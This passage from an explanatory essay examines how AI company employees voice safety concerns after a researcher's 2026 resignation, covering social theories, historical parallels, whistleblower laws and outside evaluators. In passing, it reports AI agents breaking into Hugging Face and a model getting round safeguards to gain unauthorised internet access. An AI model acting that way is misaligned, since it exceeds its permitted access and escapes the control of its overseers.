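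These theories suggest why a resignation can have more influence than the person's rank would suggest. In Granovetter's first crowd, the person with a threshold of 1 is indispensable because of their place in the sequence, whatever their job. A public resignation also reaches employees at other companies, whom a private complaint cannot reach. They know their colleagues have read it too, so the subject becomes easier to raise at work. When a famous scientist leaves, people may suspect a power struggle or plans for a new company, while an ordinary researcher has fewer obvious ulterior motives.

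Rank still has some influence. In Granovetter's basic model, everybody counts equally, but he recognised that people may give extra weight to what their friends do. They may do the same with senior colleagues.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training, the stage in which an AI model learns from huge amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* He took his concerns to his managers at Anthropic and considered a safety job there, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the race between the companies. Before leaving, he talked to Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI two years earlier and told him he was right to go.

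On 8 September he announced his resignation on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026).

Two more senior people still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned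 they are". Earlier resignations from AI companies had rarely drawn this kind of support from people who stayed.

According to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times, one employee inside Anthropic wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. Another said it was what they had all been saying. This is close to Kuran's theory, in which many people hold a view privately and one person's candour lets the others admit it.

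In a passage printed in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things carefully to sound sensible in the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. This is a claim about preference falsification, though he did not use the term. The Center for AI Safety had noted a similar reluctance in 2023, writing in the introduction to its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

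However, the belief itself was public. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed that statement. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. Employees seem to have mostly kept private how frightened they personally were and what they thought of their own employers.

Preference falsification can also hide doubts about the danger of AI. A researcher at Anthropic who thinks the danger is exaggerated may keep quiet once respected colleagues have said that AI may kill everyone.

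### What happened in the following week

The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, who described discussions in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners about how to organise. Six of them said that some workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the companies needed to slow down. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google DeepMind the following month, wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all".

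On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The group had begun as an informal project to strengthen safeguards and help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. The coalition's size is unclear, which makes its influence hard to judge.

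The executives moved quickly too. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis supported him. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

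The most concrete promise was to admit embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with access like an employee's. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposal included offices, badges and company laptops for them. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it and had started to let assessors in by November. But some other technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

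Politicians also responded. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon was due to testify before New York City Council in October at its speaker's request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with getting three senators with opposing views on AI to back the same legislation, which a decade of hearings had not done. These are signs of political attention, but at the end of November Amodei was still setting out what a federal law should contain.

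Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, had resigned earlier, in February 2026, and published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He outranked Coxon, and the press covered his letter widely, but it did not lead to a comparable wave of public statements by his colleagues or to promises from executives.

Sharma wrote about several connected crises, not only AI, and about how hard it was to let one's values govern one's actions. He said he wanted to study poetry. Coxon accused two named companies of a particular kind of recklessness and asked researchers at the laboratories directly whether they should stay quiet or demand different conditions. A colleague can more easily agree in public with an accusation like Coxon's than with a general statement of unease.

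Sharma also left five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In Granovetter's terms, that attack may have lowered the thresholds of people who had ignored Sharma. The two resignations differed in so many ways that we can't tell how much of the contrast came from wording and how much from timing.

Thresholds for speaking out can also rise again. OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang and two other safety researchers in October. According to Engadget, Wang wrote that the lesson for the remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Employees who believed Wang's account would want more colleagues to join them before speaking out than they had wanted before the firings.

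### Had the companies already changed course?

The executives spoke within days of Coxon, but he may not be the reason they did, because several relevant events came before his resignation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some evaluations or training |
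| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a model more powerful than Astra |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist calls for a coordinated slowdown |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and other executives support it |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model |

In "Pacing the Frontier", employees of rival companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*). They did not ask for an immediate pause. The petition had more than 1,100 signatories at the start, according to OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), and more than 1,300 by September, according to Nolan.

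By comparison, the "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 had 13 signatories. Part of the hundredfold increase may reflect growing concern, but the two letters also carried very different risks for employees. The 2024 signatories, some of them anonymous, criticised their employers. The 2026 signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic itself said "We support this petition" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). An employee who signs the same letter as the chief executive has little reason to fear punishment, but the signature is little evidence of whether that employee would oppose the chief executive.

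The letter did not stop the race either. A month after Pachocki and other OpenAI leaders signed it, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. The signatories had asked the government to act, so signing did not commit OpenAI to anything.

Pachocki went further on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, by calling for a coordinated slowdown and state intervention, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Amodei might also have been working on his 3,800-word essay before the resignation. Coxon himself said the Hugging Face attack had made agreements among American laboratories more feasible, in the thread reproduced by Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. The attack had also alarmed employees, and nine people told The New York Times that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic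 and Google DeepMind had met afterwards to discuss what to do.

The evidence that Coxon influenced others is strongest for other employees. Hubinger and Marks were replying to him, and workers at several companies said his resignation prompted them to speak. His influence on the executives is harder to establish. The Hugging Face attack probably did more to make them willing to endorse a slowdown, but Coxon may be the reason they did so that week and in such similar terms.

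The two laboratories' later decisions are also difficult to attribute. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, and that incident is the obvious explanation for the delay. But when Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would not begin pre-training its next model until at least January, he said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

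Staff pressure may have contributed. Six days earlier, Axios had described growing alarm about unreleased models at both companies, based on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders wanted training halted, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. But Amodei had been publicly arguing for a slower pace since September. Anthropic had also completed its stock-market listing less than two weeks before he announced the delay, so it no longer had to worry about hurting the sale. People outside the company can't tell how much each of these factors mattered.

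Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. He called this a small first step, but it is more than employees had secured with their letter in July.

### Physicists who refused missile-defence money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept the programme's money. They argued that a shield reliable enough to protect the population was not technically feasible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race.

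By May 1986 the organisers had counted about 6,500 signatures, roughly 3,700 from professors and senior researchers and the rest from graduate students and junior staff. The signatories included 57% of the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments. In Granovetter's terms, a physicist in one of those departments could sign with most colleagues already on the list.

The government did not give way. Congress raised the programme's budget from about $1.4 billion in fiscal year 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987, although this was far less than Reagan had requested. Only a small share went to universities, since weapons laboratories and defence companies did most of the work. The office that funded academic research reported thousands of applications, so it could replace researchers who refused its money. Some of those researchers would probably never have applied anyway.

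The pledge may have had more effect as expert testimony than as a boycott. It showed Congress that many of the country's best physicists did not believe in the shield. In 1987 an American Physical Society study of laser and particle-beam weapons found that researchers would need a decade or more just to learn whether the weapons could work. The government never built Reagan's shield, but technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War explain this at least as well as the pledge does. The physicists did not settle the matter for good, and in 2025 President Trump ordered a new missile-defence system with interceptors in space.

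### Google staff and Project Maven

Google's employees had more success in 2018, because they worked for the company whose decision they wanted to change. About 4,000 of them signed a letter to Sundar Pichai against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract involving drone footage. They asked him to cancel it and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

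On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not seek a new contract when the existing one ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published the AI principles that ruled out weapons. This was less than the staff had asked for, because Google finished the work it had agreed to do and kept the right to take on other military contracts.

The concession also cost Google little money. The contract was reportedly worth between $9 million and $15 million, at most about a hundredth of one per cent of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Internal emails mentioned possible growth to $250 million a year, but losing even that would have hurt Google far less than losing the goodwill of engineers it needed for everything else.

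Google's ban on weapons lasted almost seven years, until February 2025. Meanwhile, the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other suppliers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, Anthropic made the AI model that Maven used in 2026. The protesters kept Google out of this work for a time but did not stop the military from getting the system.

Google gave way in 2018 but not later, and the number of signatures does not explain the difference. About 5% of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees signed the letter against Maven. Nearly the same share of DeepMind's staff signed the letter against military contracts in 2024, but Google kept the contracts. At most a few hundred of the company's approximately 190,000 employees, or around 0.3%, signed the open letter of April 2026. By then Google's rivals were also accepting military work, so refusing would have meant giving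 up a growing market and angering a government that had just punished Anthropic.

### Do scarce skills give researchers leverage?

According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, an AI company would negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to leave, because each is worth tens of millions of dollars and is almost impossible to replace. On this view, these researchers hardly need the legal protections that coffee shop workers would.

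A simple calculation shows how far this goes. An employer has a financial reason to give way when

*pnv* > *C*

where *n* people threaten to leave, *p* is the chance that they mean it, *v* is what the company would lose with each of them, and *C* is the cost of the concession. Suppose 12 researchers are worth $30 million each and there is an even chance that they will go. The expected loss is $180 million. That would be ample to make a company drop a $15 million contract, but not to make it accept a delay that costs $2 billion. At the same odds, it would take 134 researchers to match that cost. Losing an entire team at once might hurt more than the sum suggests, especially if its members joined a rival.

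The physicists also had scarce skills, but the government did not need them in particular for most of the programme. Google did need its AI researchers in 2026, but they signed letters and left one at a time, so the number leaving together was never large when the company was deciding. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, with jobs waiting at Microsoft, and the board gave way within days. Scarce skills seem to help when people act together before the decision and their employer cannot get the work done elsewhere.

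Competition between companies makes it harder for dissent to change decisions, because executives can answer almost any demand for caution by pointing out that a rival will go ahead. Astral Codex Ten proposes that employees of different companies make agreements with each other. For example, if OpenAI's managers wanted to hide more of a model's reasoning because Anthropic might do it first, staff at both companies could promise to strike against the design. Astral Codex Ten concedes that such a deal might be on the edge of legality, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the design. Two people told The New York Times that the companies also feared an antitrust case if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

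Researchers can also put pressure on a company by making it less attractive to work for. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that laboratories fear their staff will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to keep and recruit people. His example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been promoting privately. It would have allowed the government to halt the training of a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single federal court, and would have overridden many state safety laws.

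After fierce criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws. But according to Wiblin, it still had not offered to let states halt training, which he considers the most important power. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas", a qualification that could still allow the exception Wiblin objects to. Much of this criticism came from outside the company, so the episode is weak evidence about what employees can achieve.

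Researchers may not keep any leverage they have from being scarce. Astral Codex Ten urges them to organise soon, because AI systems could begin to replace them as early as the following year. A company whose models do more of its research can lose more people before it has to negotiate. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted governments to be able to slow down this automation of AI development, so researchers could lose their bargaining power just as the danger they warned about becomes more serious.

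## What happens to researchers who report concerns, and do protections help?

A researcher who speaks up alone lacks the protection of a group and has to rely on the law and the employer's promises. How often such researchers suffer for it depends heavily on who is counted.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought fewer than one in five of them to light. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

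The 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, a poll of American workers, gives a much lower figure. According to a summary by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 45% had seen wrongdoing at work, 65% of those had reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. In a workforce of 1,000, about 290 people would have reported wrongdoing, 64 of them would say they had suffered retaliation, and about 160 would have seen wrongdoing but kept quiet. Nearly half of the workers who kept quiet gave fear of retaliation as a reason.

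Both figures could be right, because an employee whose company listens and fixes the problem seldom becomes known. Let *r* be the share of people who suffer retaliation after reporting, *a* the chance that such a case becomes public, and *b* the chance that a case becomes public when nobody punishes the employee. The share of public cases that involve retaliation is then

*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

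If *r* is 0.22, *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.03, the answer is 82%. The values of *a* and *b* are invented, but they show how a sample of famous cases can make retaliation look nearly four times as common as it is.

Samples of known cases can also understate the harm. A company may pay someone it has punished to keep quiet, and people who expect the worst treatment may never report anything. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007), a consulting firm, points out that several employees at each fraudulent company must have known about part of the fraud. The survey is limited too, because it relies on people's accounts of how their employers treated them and covers much pettier misconduct than a large fraud. A researcher who quietly tells a manager about a faulty test will probably be treated more like the people in the survey, while one who publicly accuses the company of endangering people should expect treatment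 closer to what Dyck and colleagues found.

In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, to study who reports wrongdoing and who suffers retaliation for it. Personal traits, the workplace and the type of wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they actually had. To their surprise, people who were closer to the wrongdoer were more willing to report. They concluded that the workplace, including support from superiors, probably predicted retaliation better than the whistleblower's character did.

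In the Amsterdam experiment, far more students expected to report the experimenter than did so, which fits the gap between intention and action. But Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, complains that researchers had hardly examined this gap since 2005, although they often mentioned it. Much of the literature also assumes that the whistleblower is right. *The Sound of Silence*, a review by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, openly assumes that every complaint is warranted. Complaints about AI are often predictions that qualified colleagues dispute, so a company that rejects one may simply disagree with it.

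### The EPA's dissenters

In June 2025, employees of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "declaration of dissent" addressed to its administrator, Lee Zeldin. They alleged, among other things, that his leadership undermined scientific consensus to the benefit of polluters, according to Government Executive's *EPA workers disciplined for dissent letter get legal aid from whistleblower groups* (2026). Published signature counts range from about 170 to more than 600, probably because some people signed anonymously and others later.

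On 3 July the EPA put about 140 signers of a letter of dissent on leave and told them they were under investigation. It later fired 20 of them and suspended the rest, according to a letter from senators released by Senator Murray's office (2026). Earlier counts of the dismissals were lower. The employees' union said about 100 people had received two-week unpaid suspensions, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Suspends Dozens of Employees Who Signed Letter of Dissent* (2025).

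In an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, an EPA spokeswoman said that the declaration contained inaccurate information designed to mislead the public, and that supervisors had decided each case individually after a thorough investigation. The fired employees purportedly held "public-facing" roles, according to Government Executive's *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB* (2025). The senators replied that the signers had said they were acting in a personal capacity, and that the agency had produced no evidence that the signers had used official resources.

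An agency can reasonably expect its staff to carry out lawful policies they dislike, but signing a letter is not a refusal to work. Government employees also have more legal protection for signing one than private employees do. The First Amendment limits how far the government can punish their speech on public matters. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if nobody has broken the law, but it mostly excludes mere policy disagreements.

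These rights did not prevent the punishments. Half a dozen of the dismissed employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes. In April 2026, two legal groups announced they would represent dozens of the suspended employees before the Board. A two-week suspension costs about 4% of a year's pay, while contesting it can take years. An employer can deter dissent even if it eventually loses some appeals, because colleagues see the punishment long before the ruling.

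### Dangerous but legal

Much of what AI researchers fear is legal. No law forbade Thiokol to recommend launching Challenger in the cold, and few laws forbid a company to train a model that might escape its control. Older American whistleblower laws, however, mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. Since Anthropic's stock-market listing, the act should protect an employee there who reports that the company misled shareholders about safety, but not one who reports a danger the company has honestly disclosed. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter criticized this gap.

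Legislators have dealt with it in different ways.

| Law | Whom it protects | Must the conduct be illegal? | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | No, if the danger is catastrophic | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | No | A supervisor or public body |
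| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors, applicants and others | Yes, or it must defeat the purpose of the rules | The employer, authorities and, under conditions, the public |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees and contractors | No | The employer, federal authorities or Congress |

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model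 evading its developer's control. The definition excludes lawful activities of the federal government, so the law would be little help to a Google researcher worried about what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

The law forbids a developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting its activities to certain recipients, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that those activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The list of recipients, as printed by FindLaw, includes the attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate the problem. It does not include journalists or outside safety researchers.

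Nobody knows how likely a disaster has to be before it counts as a substantial danger. Suppose a researcher estimates a 0.1% chance that a model will help someone kill a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths, 20 times the law's threshold of 50, but a judge might consider a 0.1% chance too speculative. Many disagreements inside laboratories are about risks like this.

It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report a breach of the law's own requirements, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a danger that breaks no rule. Jacob Coxon would probably have fallen outside the law both because he worked on pre-training and because he published his warning on X. Legislators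 also removed contractors from the bill and cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

California requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the reporting employee every month and give officers and directors a summary every quarter (Greenberg Traurig, *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector*, 2025). An exception keeps these summaries from any officer or director accused in the report (Tech Policy Press, *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*).

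An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction and recover legal fees. The rules of proof may be the most useful part, because the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters when an employer might have punished someone either for reporting a concern or for breaking a company rule, such as one on messaging apps.

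No publicly reported case had tested these provisions by late November 2026. The closest is the lawsuit Devin Kim filed against xAI in June (Berg, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, 2026). But xAI dismissed him in September 2025, more than three months before the provisions took effect, so he probably can't rely on them. California's suit against OpenAI rests instead on public nuisance and unfair business practices law (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta, one of the officials to whom SB 53 lets employees report, complains in the suit that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

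### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's general labour law already covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so an AI company's employee there does not have to fit SB 53's narrow definitions. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, invited workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies through a confidential online portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* expects more reports as a result and advises companies to consider investigating problems before someone else reports them. From January 2027 the state's RAISE Act will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents, which will give employees more clearly defined breaches to report.

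The European Union's protections depend even more heavily on a breach of the law. Article 87 of its AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so an employee who believes that a company has skipped this work can report a breach without proving that a disaster is likely.

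Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, whoever receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally respond in substance within three months. Employees can go straight to the authorities. The directive also protects them if they go public after the official channels have failed to act, or when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. If an employer punishes someone who has reported a concern, the law presumes retaliation until the employer proves otherwise. But most researchers at the leading laboratories work in California or London. They could send information to Brussels, but they probably could not ask a court in an EU country to reinstate them.

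British law, which covers DeepMind's London staff, protects disclosures that someone's health or safety "is being or is likely to be endangered", whether or not anyone has broken a law. But in a 2003 case about a neighbouring part of the same provision, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. If courts apply that reading to danger, a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10% may have no protection.

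Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor, go to federal court if the department took too long, and win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill was still a proposal in November 2026 and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January.

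None of the four laws in the table offers whistleblowers a reward, though Dyck and colleagues found that rewards can encourage employees to expose fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government share in the money it recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were generally unavailable. A reward for AI warnings would be harder to design, because preventing a disaster doesn't recover any money to share.

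### What the companies promise

The laboratories also have their own policies on reporting concerns. OpenAI's policy, published in October 2024, lets staff go to a manager, the legal or personnel departments, or a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, and it forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the policy, or have the report sent to board members if it concerned that executive. Google's code of conduct bans retaliation against anyone who reports a possible violation of the code, company policy or the law.

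Former employees have gained more freedom to speak since the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements contained unclear non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them. It later promised that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

These policies all work best for an employee who believes someone has broken a rule, and the company writes the rules. Before February 2025, a Google employee could have reported a weapons project as a breach of the company's AI principles. Google then deleted its ban on weapons work, so the same project might no longer have broken any rule. A researcher who thinks the company's safety policy itself is too weak can use the hotline, but the person who answers has no breach to investigate.

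Anonymity also protects researchers less when few people know about the problem. If only four people know about a failed test, an unsigned complaint about it can be narrowed down to those four. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether bans on retaliation work, because the laboratories do not routinely publish how many reports they receive or what happens to the people who make them.

### How a nuclear regulator handles dissent

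The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has a procedure for employees who think that an official position is wrong even though nobody has broken a rule. It is called the Differing Professional Opinion, and the agency's Management Directive 10.159 sets out the steps:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally with their managers.
2. If that fails, the employee submits a written statement of the agency's position, their own view and the likely consequences of ignoring it.
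3. A programme manager checks that the subject qualifies. The head of the responsible office then appoints a small panel of people who did not work on the decision, including one from a list the employee proposes.
4. The panel investigates and writes a report with recommendations.
5. The office head makes a decision and explains it in writing.
6. The employee can appeal to the agency's most senior staff official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.
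7. The agency publishes a summary, and the employee can ask it to release the case file.

Filing an opinion does not automatically suspend the disputed decision, and managers can reject the opinion, but someone has to answer it. By contrast, the Army never had to reply to Szilard's petition, and Google's senior staff could leave Alex Turner's proposal for a review body unanswered.

Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. A panel disagreed, the agency rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running. Both sides' technical arguments are now public, which is not true of any dispute over the safety of an AI model.

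Staff have mixed opinions of the process, and surveys for the agency's inspector general found that many employees doubted that it worked. In an internal study in 2018, some people who had raised differing views said they had received poor appraisals, been excluded from work or missed promotions. The participants were volunteers, so the study could not show how common such treatment was. In 2016, seven of the agency's electrical engineers were worried about a design flaw that could disable safety equipment. Instead of using the process, they filed a public petition, which any citizen can do.

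A formal process therefore doesn't remove the fear of punishment, but it makes reporting seem less futile because the employee knows that a panel will read the argument. It might work less well in a laboratory, because the panel would be judging a product its own employer wanted to release, whereas the nuclear regulator doesn't make money from selling reactors.

Panels also take months. For faster decisions, the regulator's staff have been able to decline to agree to a document while managers are still reviewing it, and to attach their reasons. This process would have suited Thiokol, where Allan McDonald refused to sign the launch recommendation and another manager signed it instead. If a written objection had been attached to the form, more senior NASA officials might have learned of the dispute.

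### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator gives researchers someone to report concerns to who works in the company's offices but outside its hierarchy. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, would have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. It encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. OpenAI had run a smaller pilot that summer.

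| | Anthropic's agreement with METR | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six from METR | One each from METR and Redwood Research |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Computers could not leave the premises |
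| Publication | METR decides, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | A broad public summary, while OpenAI received the full 61-page report |
| Can evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes, and dispute them publicly | Not independently |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms of the first agreement, and The Straits Times gives those of the pilot. METR is so far the only evaluator with Anthropic's highest level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest level and needs the company's approval to publish.

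METR seems to have won these terms by bargaining. People quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Both companies disputed this. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

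The companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. An evaluator who works at several laboratories could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Published details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker before the company repairs them. A leaked design could also speed up the race that many safety researchers want to slow. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes strict controls, including letting its computers run only approved programs. But METR's *Updates* reports that attackers still stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

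Anthropic withholds details of its architecture because of the high risk of leaks, Hindustan Times reported, but evaluators need to know about any design that would hide a model's reasoning.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess, so they can have the same reason to soften a warning as an employee who wants to stay on good terms with a manager. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away. METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack grew from a planned two days to six, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings and stated in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from the removals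 they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and edited the report.

Regulation could make evaluators less dependent, but the current rules are vague. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They add that evaluators often have too little access, information and time to be confident in their results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and leaves its timing and depth to developers.

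An employee's more immediate question is whether it is safe to talk. METR is not among the recipients listed in SB 53, so an employee who takes a concern to its staff depends mainly on Anthropic's permission. Colleagues can also easily notice who visits six evaluators in a company office. The day before Anthropic announced the agreement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for evaluators to be protected from retaliation too. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that month, partly over their contacts with an outside researcher, gave employees a reason to want the rules in writing before they agreed to talk to evaluators.

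## Should a researcher who objects stay or leave?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted colleagues at several companies to speak out. But he told an audience at Stanford University, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving," according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He thought he might have had more effect by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

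People in and around the laboratories argued over the same question that autumn. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published an essay against a position he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He defines it as the view that employees who take the danger seriously should quit, whatever their role, even if they think their company is better than its rivals.

### The case for staying

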